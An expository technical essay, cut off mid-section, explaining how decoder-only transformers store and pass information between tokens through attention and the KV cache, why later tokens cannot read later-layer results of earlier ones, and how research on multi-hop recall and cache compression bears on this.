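# What a transformer can later read of its computation at earlier tokens

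## How a transformer processes and stores a sequence of tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, and uses an operation called attention to let the computation at one item draw on the computation at others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The original version had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most large language models since have kept only the decoder. A decoder-only model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and outputs one further token at a time.

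At every token, the model runs a long computation, and very little of it shows in the text. Some of the rest stays in memory, where the computation at later tokens can use it. The architecture determines which part stays and in what form. A four-layer model processing a five-word sentence illustrates this.

### One sentence through four blocks

The example input is "Paris lies on the". Assuming each word is one token, the four tokens fill positions 1 to 4. The example model has four layers, or blocks, while GPT-3 has 96.

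The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that training fixed for that vocabulary entry. h(s,0) denotes the embedding at position s. The vector h(4,0) contains no information about Paris, because "the" gets the same embedding in every text.

The vector at each position then goes up through blocks 1 to 4. A block consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and each step adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it:

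```
m(t,l) = h(t,l−1) + attention output of block l at position t
h(t,l) = m(t,l)   + feed-forward output of block l at position t
```

Here h(t,l) is the vector at position t after block l, and m(t,l) is the intermediate sum halfway through the block. In a model with L blocks, the vector at position t starts as h(t,0) and ends as h(t,L), so the vector for "the" in the example goes from h(4,0) to h(4,4). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer adds persists unless a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what they read. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands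 in large ones.

The feed-forward step multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In the 2017 model, the vector had 512 entries and the layer in between had 2,048. This step processes each position separately, as does normalisation, a rescaling of the vector that current models apply before the attention and feed-forward steps. In a standard transformer, attention is therefore the only operation that carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. Sliding-window layers limit attention to positions within a certain distance, and hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which move information between positions by a different mechanism.

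The word "the" does not suggest a river, so attention in one of the four blocks has to bring information about Paris to position 4 for the model to continue with "Seine".

After the last block, the model normalises h(4,4) again and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, "Seine" might get 0.90 and "river" 0.04, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The software that runs the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. If it picks "Seine", that token becomes the input at position 5, and the model looks up its embedding h(5,0) and runs it through the blocks. The new column begins with only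 the identity of this token, and anything else it gets from the earlier computation must come through attention.

### How attention moves information

The attention step starts with three projections of the residual stream. Block l multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

```
q(t,l) = W_Q · norm(h(t,l−1))
k(s,l) = W_K · norm(h(s,l−1))
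v(s,l) = W_V · norm(h(s,l−1))
```

Here, t is the position that reads and s is a position it may read from. Each block has its own matrices, which stay the same while the model runs. The query represents the kind of information that would help at position t. The key represents the kind of information available at position s; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares keys to advertisements. The value is the content that moves from s to t when the query and key match.

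To measure the match, the model takes the dot product of query and key, that is, it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A softmax over the permitted positions converts these scores into weights, and the weights determine how much of each value goes into the output:

```
a(t,s) = exp( q(t,l)·k(s,l) / √d )  /  Σ_{r ≤ t} exp( q(t,l)·k(r,l) / √d )

o(t,l) = Σ_{s ≤ t} a(t,s) · v(s,l)
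```

The number d is the length of the query and key vectors. "Attention Is All You Need" divides their dot products by the square root of d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large values push the softmax into a region where training makes hardly any progress.

Suppose the scores at position 4, after the division, are 2 for "Paris", 0 for "lies", 1 for "on" and 0 for "the". Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives weights of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. The output is 0.61 times the value vector from "Paris" plus smaller multiples of the other three.

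A block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own projections. The 2017 model had eight heads with vectors of 64 entries. The block joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position t. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of a head as moving information, in which the head reads from the residual stream at one token and adds what it read to the residual stream at another. Which tokens the head connects depends on the queries and keys, and what it transfers depends on the value and output matrices.

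The dot product alone would not reflect word order, so the original design added a code for the position to each embedding. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys, but not the values, by an angle that depends on the position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this rotation in its equations for a current transformer block.

Both sums in the formula above stop at position t, a restriction called the causal mask. In practice, the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. During training, the mask keeps the model from looking up the token it should predict. Because of the mask, the column at position 2 depends only on "Paris lies", so the model never has to update the keys and values stored there as the text grows.

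### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A user's prompt is complete before the model starts on it, so the model can process all its positions together, in a phase called prefill. In the example, the hardware computes block 1 for all four positions at once, then block 2 for all four, and so on. This order works because attention in block 2 needs only what the earlier positions had computed by the end of block 1, and the same limit on depth holds at every block. According to nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, transformers are designed this way because, if early blocks could use the finished results of earlier tokens, each token would have to wait for the one before it, and training on many positions in parallel would be impossible.

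The model has to process new text one token at a time, because it can't process a token such as "Seine" before choosing it. In decoding, it runs one token through all the blocks, chooses the next, and repeats. The software stores the keys and values of all processed positions in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to rerun the whole text for every new token. This assumes that rerunning the same text would produce the same vectors.

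After prefill the cache of the example holds a key and a value for each of four positions in each of four blocks (one such pair per head, to be exact). Decoding then proceeds as follows when "Seine" comes in at position 5. Block 1 computes q(5,1), k(5,1) and v(5,1) from the embedding. The software appends the key and the value to the list for block 1. The block compares the query with all five keys, forms the weighted sum of the five values, adds it to the residual stream and runs the feed-forward step, which yields h(5,1). Blocks 2, 3 and 4 do the same with their own lists. At the end the cache has one more column:

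| | 1 "Paris" | 2 "lies" | 3 "on" | 4 "the" | 5 "Seine" (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block 4 | k(1,4), v(1,4) | k(2,4), v(2,4) | k(3,4), v(3,4) | k(4,4), v(4,4) | k(5,4), v(5,4) |
| Block 3 | k(1,3), v(1,3) | k(2,3), v(2,3) | k(3,3), v(3,3) | k(4,3), v(4,3) | k(5,3), v(5,3) |
| Block 2 | k(1,2), v(1,2) | k(2,2), v(2,2) | k(3,2), v(3,2) | k(4,2), v(4,2) | k(5,2), v(5,2) |
| Block 1 | k(1,1), v(1,1) | k(2,1), v(2,1) | k(3,1), v(3,1) | k(4,1), v(4,1) | k(5,1), v(5,1) |

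The cache always lags one token behind the text. In the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on sharing caches between models, a decoding step takes the previous token and the existing cache, and returns the next token along with the previous token's cache entries. When the model picks "Seine", that token has no keys or values yet. The model computes them only when it processes "Seine" as an input.

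The stored keys and values take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives their size in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, where L is the number of blocks, H the number of key-value heads, D the length of each vector, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 is there because keys and values are stored separately. A model with 70 billion parameters, 80 blocks, 8 key-value heads and vectors of 128 entries stores 163,840 numbers for each token, or 320 KiB at two bytes per number. A text of 128K tokens takes up about 40 GiB. Storage would be larger still if each query head had its own keys and values, but in such models several query heads share one set.

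Large as it is, the cache leaves out most of what the model computed:

| Computed at position s in block l | In the cache? | How it can affect later positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key and value | Yes | Later queries in the same block meet them directly |
| Query | No | Through the attention weights at position s |
| Attention weights | No | Through the sum that the block adds to the residual stream |
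| Feed-forward activations | No | Through the result that the block adds to the residual stream |
| Residual stream h(s,l) | No | Through the keys and values that the next block makes from it |

The attention formula shows why the model doesn't need to keep queries. The output at position 5 depends on q(5,l) and the keys and values of positions 1 to 5, but not on q(4,l), which the model used earlier when "the" attended to "Paris". The block also discards the weights of 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08 after computing the weighted sum, so no later position can look up that "the" gave most of its attention to "Paris". The query and weights affect later positions only through the changed residual stream at position 4, from which higher blocks compute that position's keys and values. Similarly, the feed-forward step adds the result of its second matrix multiplication to the residual stream, and the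 model discards the intermediate activations that produced it (2,048 numbers in the 2017 model).

### Readable, used and reportable

Suppose the keys and values at position 4 carry the information that the text is about to mention a river. We would still need to determine separately whether a later position can read this information, whether the model uses it, and whether the model could report it to a user.

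A state is readable if it can affect the computation at a later position through attention. The architecture determines this, as described by the formulas above. Being readable is different from being decodable, which means that a researcher can recover information from the activations, typically with a probe (a small classifier or regression trained for the purpose). A probe has direct access to the residual stream, while later positions have access only to keys and values. Even if a probe recovers information, the model may not use it, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out about information on upcoming events in a story.

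To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to intervene on that state and watch the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, in which a closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed one. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. Cutting the attention link to the matching open bracket lowered that accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. However, further interventions indicated that the depth directions help to steer the attention link. The models were also very small, a single link can solve the task, and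 Sharma and colleagues did not test larger models.

A model can also use information that it cannot put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after being asked either for the next word, which had to be an adjective, or for that word's part of speech. The researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to say a given word. Directions for "adjective" appeared in the passage only when the question was about the part of speech, although the model correctly supplied an adjective when asked for the next word. In a related test, the researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a part made up of such directions, which accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one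 concept for another in the smaller part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. A swap of equal size in the remainder did so in 5 percent.

A model's correct report of its earlier computation is weak evidence that it read any state from that computation. If a model is asked which word it had expected after "Paris lies on the", it could answer "Seine" by processing the sentence again, without using any state from the first time. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "introspection" only for accurate reports that causally depend on the internal state and that an outsider without special access could not give.

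Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a vector for a concept such as "death" to the middle-layer activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers, while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The wording of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cached keys and values. Under a plain prompt, the model still answered "no", and the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. But the stored state was readable and had altered the later computation. When they applied the output matrix to intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens, the two cases differed clearly. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last two or three.

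## Which layers of an earlier position a later one can read

Block l makes the keys and values at position s from h(s,l−1), the residual stream before block l has added anything to it. When a later position t attends to s in block l, it therefore gets results from blocks 1 to l−1 only. What block l computes at s goes into h(s,l), and the first keys and values that depend on it are those of the next block:

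```
block l at position s adds its results         →  h(s,l)
block l+1 projects h(s,l)                      →  k(s,l+1), v(s,l+1)
block l+1 at a later position t reads them     →  m(t,l+1)
```

Later positions can read what block l computed at an earlier position only in block l+1 and above. This applies to both the attention and feed-forward steps of block l, since both add their output after the block has made its keys and values. Distance in the text makes no difference, so a token 1,000 positions back is as many blocks away as the previous token. Passing the result through a position in between takes an extra block, because that position must first add what it read to its own residual stream. Later positions cannot read the results of the last block, L, because there is no block L+1.

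For example, a four-block model might be given the prompt "The river through Paris flows into the". With one token per word, "Paris" is at position 4 and the final "the" is at position 7. The model could get to "English Channel" by first working out that the river is the Seine and then recalling where the Seine ends. Suppose it identifies the Seine at position 4 in block 3, and that only the feed-forward step of block 2 stores where the Seine ends.

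| Block running at "the" | State of "Paris" behind the keys and values | Does it include "Seine"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | h(4,0) | No |
| 2 | h(4,1) | No, though the model needs it here |
| 3 | h(4,2) | No |
| 4 | h(4,3) | Yes |

Block 4 can copy "Seine" to position 7, but after that only block 4's feed-forward step is left, and that step's weights do not contain the fact. When the model decodes one token at a time, k(4,4) and v(4,4) are already in the cache when block 2 starts on position 7, but block 2 cannot use them because each block reads only its own row of the cache.

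The model could still answer correctly if it identified the river in block 1, or if block 4 held a second copy of the fact. It could also write "Seine" into the text. The new token would then enter the first block as an embedding, and block 2 at any later position could read it.

### Why the rule exists

The rule looks wasteful during generation. The essay *information flow in transformers* describes how the computation for each new word starts without access to the well-processed results from earlier words and regains it block by block, although all of those results are already in memory.

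The restriction allows training to run in parallel, which would be impossible if block 2 at "the" had to wait for the output of block 3 at "Paris". The essay compares older recurrent networks to a nested loop over positions and layers, whereas training a transformer takes a single loop over layers. It also stresses that the model performs the same computation whether it runs in parallel or sequentially. This is necessary because the model trains in parallel but generates text sequentially. Lifting the restriction only for generation would give the blocks inputs of a kind they never received in training.

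The essay also describes a trade-off between how much computation has gone into the data a block reads and how many blocks are left to process it. Early blocks read "weak" data with many blocks left, while late blocks read "strong" data with few left. In a model with L blocks, a later position that reads a result of block l can process it with the feed-forward step of block l+1 and then L−l−1 complete blocks. In an 80-block model, that leaves 59 complete blocks for a result from block 20 and three for a result from block 76.

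Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, removed this restriction by combining the states from all layers at a position into one weighted sum that every layer at later positions could attend to. They argued that an ordinary transformer can't keep track of something that changes often, because each update of a stored value ends up one layer higher, until no layers are left. They tested this on toy tasks picked to expose the limitation. In one, the model had to follow an agent's position through 100 random moves on a small grid. The ordinary transformer reached 68 percent accuracy and the feedback model 100 percent. In another, the models tracked three variables through 100 program statements, and the scores were 33.7 and 99.1 percent. Doubling the ordinary transformer from four layers to eight raised its score on that task only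 to 47.4 percent.

The effect is much smaller on ordinary text. In *The Recurrent Transformer*, Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) had block l make its stored keys and values from h(s,l) instead of h(s,l−1), so that later positions can read a result of block l in block l itself. They trained models with 300 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. With 12 layers, the prediction loss was 2.867, compared with 2.896 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. A six-layer version reached 2.86, lower than the 2.892 of a 24-layer ordinary transformer. But each layer had to process the training text position by position, which required a special schedule for moving data through memory and batches of 512 sequences to be practical.

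### Feed-forward results do reach later tokens

Under the layer rule, later positions can read the feed-forward results of every block except the last. A discussion under Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* included the stronger claim that the feed-forward networks at a new token have no access to the feed-forward states of earlier tokens, which is wrong if taken literally. If it were true, the model might lack information about which lines of thought had already failed.

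After this correction, the objection applied only to the intermediate activations inside the feed-forward step, which the model does discard. The reply was that the step's input fully determines these activations, so no information is lost, and that the step is so shallow that repeating it takes little compute. The remaining question for both sides was about duplicated work.

The layer rule makes the duplication harder than the reply suggests. The input of the feed-forward step in block l is m(s,l). Later positions can read it only in block l+1, after the step's output has been added to it. By then they have passed block l and can't apply its weights to what they read. To repeat the work, position t has to rebuild a similar input and run it through block l at the same time as, or after, position s. This is possible in principle, because t can attend to everything that s could attend to, but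 the rebuilt input has to share the residual stream at t with whatever else the model is computing there.

### How many paths there are

Information can take many routes from one position to another. Let it start in the residual stream at position s just before block a, and let it arrive m positions further on, after the attention step of block a+n. On the way it meets n+1 attention steps. At each of them it either stays in its column or jumps to a later one, and the jumps have to add up to m:

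```
x_0 + x_1 + ... + x_n = m,    each x_i a whole number, 0 or larger
```

To count the solutions, write m dots in a row and place n dividers among them. The dots before the first divider give x_0, those between the first and second give x_1, and so on. There are m+n places in the row, and choosing n of them for the dividers fixes the solution, so the number of paths is

```
C(m+n, n) = (m+n)! / (m! · n!)
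```

For m = 2 and n = 1 this gives 3. Information about position 3 in block 1, for example, can reach position 5 in block 2 as follows:

| Attention in block 1 | Attention in block 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Position 5 reads position 3 | The information stays at position 5 |
| Position 4 reads position 3 | Position 5 reads position 4 |
| The information stays at position 3 | Position 5 reads position 3 |

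The number of paths grows extremely fast. An 80-block model has roughly 10^121 paths from its first block to its last over a distance of 1,000 positions. The full number is even higher, because this count treats staying in a column as one option, although information there can go either through the feed-forward step or around it.

The number of paths from earlier positions to a later one does not measure how much of the earlier computation the later position can access. A model whose value matrices contained only zeros would have exactly as many paths and would transmit nothing between positions. The paths are similar to the terms of an expanded product. Multiplying out (1+a)(1+b)(1+c) gives eight terms, and a product of 80 such brackets has about 10^24, yet the result is still a single number. Likewise, all paths that end at position t after block l end in the same vector h(t,l), which might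 have 8,192 entries. Whatever leaves position s through block l also has to pass through keys and values made from one vector of that width, and these can be narrower still.

The paths also contribute unequally. In the recurrent design described above, Oncescu and colleagues found that longer chains of reads had a smaller effect. For a simplified layer, they proved that a contribution passing through the value matrix r times is multiplied by α^r, where α is the scale of each attention update and is typically below 1. This result doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary transformer, which has its chains across layers instead of within one, but it illustrates how a huge number of long paths can have little total effect.

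Still, the count shows that information doesn't depend on a single link, since a position in between can pick it up and pass it on. The total amount available to read also grows with the text, because every new position adds its own keys and values in every block. But none of the 10^121 paths leads down to an earlier block, so block 2 at "the" can't read the output of block 3 at "Paris".

### Facts that arrive too late

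Whether this matters in practice depends on which layers trained models use for which computations. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this with questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then to Yoko Ono. They looked at cases where a model answered correctly about each fact separately but failed on the combination, and suspected that it identified the bridge entity only after the layers that held the second fact.

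To find the layer at which an entity appears, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one position into a different prompt to get the model to describe what the vector stands for. In questions that LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") at layer 7.7 on average. The final answer appeared later, as expected, at the last token of the prompt around layer 16.9. In four of the six models they tested, the bridge appeared later on average in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right. The gap was clear in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9 against 8.9) and tiny in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the questions they got wrong.

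Their main test, back-patching, breaks the layer rule on purpose. They recorded the residual stream at one position after a late layer, then reran the same prompt with the recorded vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. Depending on the model and position, this produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions.

This result is weaker than it sounds because a question counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such combinations, so some of the successes could be luck. Biran and colleagues describe back-patching as a method of analysis, not a practical way to run a model. Patching "Imagine" lets later tokens read an advanced state in low layers, which they can't do in a normal forward pass. Patching the last token only gives that token more layers for its own computation. In the LLaMA models, patching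 the last token helped more, so their bigger problem may have been too few layers left at that position.

Vision-language models offer another test, since they often recognise what is in an image only in their middle layers. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 of these models questions about things shown in images, and compared their answers with those of the underlying language model given each thing's name as text. They counted only images that the model had identified correctly. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate with the image. For LLaVA-MORE-8B, accuracy was 41 percent with text and 23 percent with the image. In the three LLaVA models they examined more closely, probes could identify the object well only from the middle layers on, after the early feed-forward steps that the text model used to recall facts. In Gemma-3-12B, which lost no accuracy,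 the probes already worked in the early layers.

Venhoff and colleagues then copied the text model's early feed-forward outputs into the LLaVA models, which closed 35 percent of the gap on average. Copying them to random positions closed 16 percent. Back-patching closed only 13 percent when they used a fixed range of source and target layers for each model instead of searching for a combination that worked. I think this is good evidence that the early steps were missing something they needed. It is also a reason to be cautious about the earlier back-patching numbers, although those came from different models and a different task.

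Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied the effect of a late state when a later token reads it. Their prompts had the form "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. On 568 such questions about people, Llama 2 7B answered correctly 52.3 percent of the time and gave the bridge entity (here, Maria) 42.4 percent of the time. In the failures, the last position picked up the information from "mother" around layer 28, in a model whose layers run from 0 to 31. Some weights in these last layers did lead from Maria to Leopold, so the second fact was still somewhat accessible, but reading "mother" raised the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold". Yu and colleagues therefore agree only in part with the too-late explanation, because the late state competes with the answer that the model should derive from it.

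They also added an attention step that lets a low layer read the outputs of higher layers at all positions. The model first processes the prompt normally, then runs again with the output of this step added to the low layer's input. With the step at layer 6, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and by similar amounts in three other models. In the Mozart example, the step read the states of layers 27 to 30 at "mother". Training itself may explain part of the gain, because they trained the added weights and compared the result with the original models. A comparison between layers is more informative. They trained the same kind of addition at each layer of Llama 7B on sums of three numbers, and it worked best at layer 6, where it raised accuracy from 67.1 to 93.2 percent. Above layer 6, accuracy fell steadily with each higher placement, as one would expect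 if information is less useful when it arrives late.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why the upper layers can't do the second step by training an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own but only some of the two-fact combinations. The model learned to answer new combinations as long as the second fact had been the second step of some combination in training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance.

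The bridge entity was in place by layer 5. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer by then, and a linear map predicted the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5. The upper layers had learned to pass the answer on without learning the fact behind it. Training the layers from 5 upwards further, with the single facts presented as internal vectors, substantially improved accuracy on the failing combinations. So the few remaining layers were enough for the second step once they had learned the facts. In this model, "too late" meant that the bridge entity arrived after the layers that stored the facts needed for the second step.

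In another version, the top four layers used the same weights as the bottom four. That model generalised to all types of combinations, because a state that reached the upper half could use the same knowledge there. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) likewise found that models which run the same layers repeatedly can combine facts in ways that ordinary transformers struggle with. More repetitions let the models combine longer chains of facts, but too many made the predictions worse.

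All of this assumes that models work through such questions one step at a time, which they may not always do. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. For two-step questions in Llama 3, the bridge appeared first, as usual, around layer 4.6 at the subject of the question, and the answer appeared around layer 10.1 at the last token. For four-step questions, the final answer appeared at the last token around layer 4.2, before the first bridge appeared at the subject, around layer 5.6. Strict step-by-step lookup could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related entities at once and that later attention selects among them. Decoding an answer at an early layer doesn't prove that the model relies on it there, but the too-late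 explanation has much better support for two-step questions than for longer ones.

When a model finds the bridge too late, it can write the bridge out as text and then process it from block 1. Venhoff and colleagues prompted their vision-language models to reason in text before answering, and Pixtral-Large improved from 56 to 71 percent. Its text-only counterpart, which had the name from the start, gained only 4 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, going from 19 to 18 percent.

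## How much of a readable state its keys and values carry

When the layer rule allows a later position to read h(s,l), that position receives only a transformed version of the vector. Block l+1 normalises h(s,l), multiplies it by the key and value matrices, and adds the resulting value to the values of many other positions. Each of these steps can make two different states indistinguishable to a later position.

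Normalisation loses the least information. It divides the state vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling a state doesn't change its keys and values. This removes only the vector's overall length, which is one number out of the thousand or more needed to describe the state.

### How a weighted sum hides its parts

Suppose two earlier positions have value vectors with two entries each, and a head at a later position gives both a weight of 0.5. Two different pasts can then produce the same output:

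```
Past A:  0.5·(4,0) + 0.5·(0,4) = (2,2)
Past B:  0.5·(1,3) + 0.5·(3,1) = (2,2)
```

If the keys are also the same in both pasts, nothing the model computes from this output can depend on which past occurred.

A query that puts more weight on one position can separate the two pasts. If the first position's score is about 2.2 higher than the second's, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The output is then (3.6, 0.4) for past A and (1.2, 2.8) for past B, both close to the first position's value. This works only if the keys differ, because two positions with the same key get the same weight from every query.

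A second head can also distinguish the two pasts. If it reads the same values with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it gets (3,1) from past A and (1.5, 2.5) from past B. Together, the two heads' outputs determine both values exactly. For example, in past A, twice the second head's output minus the first head's output gives (4,0), the value at the first position.

Full recovery of this kind takes as many different weightings as there are positions, which isn't feasible for a long text. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values per block, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), a survey of ways to shrink the cache. A later position therefore gets eight weighted sums from each set, although the text may have 100,000 positions. These sums can't carry the whole cache at once, so the queries have to select what is relevant. But values stay in the cache after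 they are read, and each new token brings new queries.

Softmax weights also add up to 1, so a head takes its full amount from somewhere even if no position has anything useful for it. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes how transformers often put much of this weight on the first few tokens, known as attention sinks, regardless of their meaning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead adds a learned term, with no value attached, to each head's softmax denominator. In the example "Paris lies on the" from the first section, the exponentials added up to 12.11. A learned term of 109 would lower the weight of "Paris" from 0.61 to 0.06, and the head would pass on almost nothing.

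### Value width and residual width

In the 2017 transformer, the values of a block's heads had 512 entries in total, as many as the residual stream. A design like this could pass on the whole state apart from its length, and it would be easy to conclude that values in general carry the residual stream forward without much loss of dimension. The configurations that Qasim and colleagues and Singh list show that this depends on the model:

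| Model | Key-value heads × head width | Value entries per block | Residual width | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 × 128 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 × 128 | 256 | 1,536 | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 6% |

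So the claim could be true of Qwen3-0.6B, but it is false of any single block in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each block's value matrix maps 1,536 dimensions to 256, so the state can change in at least 1,280 independent directions without affecting the value. The keys add another 256 entries, but they affect later positions only through the attention weights. Even a share of 100 percent makes lossless transfer possible rather than certain, because a trained matrix can still shrink some directions to almost nothing.

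A narrow value can still identify a state if there are few candidates. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes two ways for an attacker with access to the cache to reconstruct a user's text. The first inverts the key and value matrices to recover the vector that entered the block. This works mainly in the first block, where that vector is a token's embedding, and it is limited by architectural constraints. The second runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model and picks the one whose keys and values are closest to the stolen ones. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes only 17 bits to index, so 256 numbers can be enough to tell its entries apart, even though they can't reproduce an arbitrary vector of 1,536 numbers.

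The other reply in favour of the claim is that different blocks can pass on different parts of the state. Each block has its own value matrix, so block 11 can pass on a direction that block 10 dropped. The 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B store 7,168 value entries per position, almost five times the residual width. If the state didn't change between blocks and the matrices covered different directions, six blocks could transmit all of it.

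This reply is sound but incomplete. The last part of the state would arrive five blocks after the first, leaving fewer blocks to process it. The receiving position also has only 1,536 entries, which it needs for its own token and for everything it reads from other positions. And training rewards good predictions, which rarely require a complete copy of an earlier state.

### Effective rank

A head can use at most as many directions as its width. Qasim and colleagues measured how many matter in practice for matching queries to keys. For each head, they multiplied the query matrix by the transposed key matrix. The product determines the attention score for any pair of states. They split it into independent components and counted how many of the largest are needed to reach 90 percent of the total squared strength, a count called the effective rank.

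The average effective rank was 21.2 out of 64 for SmolLM2-135M, 20.0 out of 64 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70.2 out of 256 for Gemma 3-4B, or 27 to 33 percent of the head width. In Gemma, 3 of 136 heads had an effective rank of 10 or less, and one in the first block had a rank of 1.

Removing the weaker components of the projections can change most of a model's output. When Qasim and colleagues cut the rank of the projections in the two smaller models from 64 to 32, the remaining components held more than 95 percent of the squared strength, but only 15 percent of the generated tokens matched the original output. Below a rank of 15, the match was 5 to 10 percent.

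The 15 percent somewhat overstates the damage, because a single changed token can change the rest of a text even if the model is still working well. But the predicted probabilities also moved very far from the original ones (a KL divergence of 10.9, where 0 means identical). The cut applied to all heads and blocks at once, so small errors could build up from block to block.

The effective rank also describes how a position finds earlier positions, not what it receives from them. Qasim and colleagues didn't measure it for the value matrices, so their figure of 27 to 33 percent doesn't show how much of a state the values carry.

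### Shared heads and compressed entries

Most methods for saving cache memory also restrict what later positions can read. The most common method is sharing key-value heads among query heads, which is why the shares in the table above are low. The query heads in a group can still attend to different positions, but they all receive the same projection of the state at any given position. If the shared value matrix drops a direction, no head in the group can read it in that block.

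*Grouped Value Attention* (2026) stores no separate keys. The model keeps the grouped values, because attention needs them for its weighted sum, and computes each head's keys from them with an extra matrix. Anything a query needs to match therefore has to be in the value. An ordinary model can use the key to store information that only helps later positions find the token, but here that information has to share the value's limited space with the content.

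DeepSeek-V2 compresses the keys and values of all its heads together. According to Singh, it stores 576 numbers per token and layer, with 512 in a vector shared by all 128 heads and 64 for position. Llama 3 70B stores 2,048. Each DeepSeek-V2 head has its own matrices for making keys and values from the shared vector, but these matrices can use only the 512 numbers in it.

The models in *DeepSeek-V4* also compress across tokens. One stored entry covers 4 tokens in some layers and 128 in others. Each entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value, while the residual width is 4,096 in the smaller model, V4-Flash, and 7,168 in V4-Pro. For each of the 512 numbers, a softmax over the tokens determines how much each token contributes, so different numbers can come from different tokens. A layer with 128 tokens per entry stores an average of four numbers per token.

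This is again a weighted sum, but the model fixes its weights when it stores the entry, before any later query exists. In the example with the two pasts, a sharper query could recover the first value, but no query could if the model had stored only the sum (2,2). In these layers, the model can no longer read individual tokens, except for the part that dominates the mixture. To compensate, every layer can also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed.

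In the layers with 4 tokens per entry, a small scoring network also limits each query to the highest-scoring 512 entries in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro. A text of a million tokens has 250,000 such entries, so each query in V4-Flash reads about 0.2 percent of them. The compression is permanent, but the selection can change with each token.

### Fewer states per token

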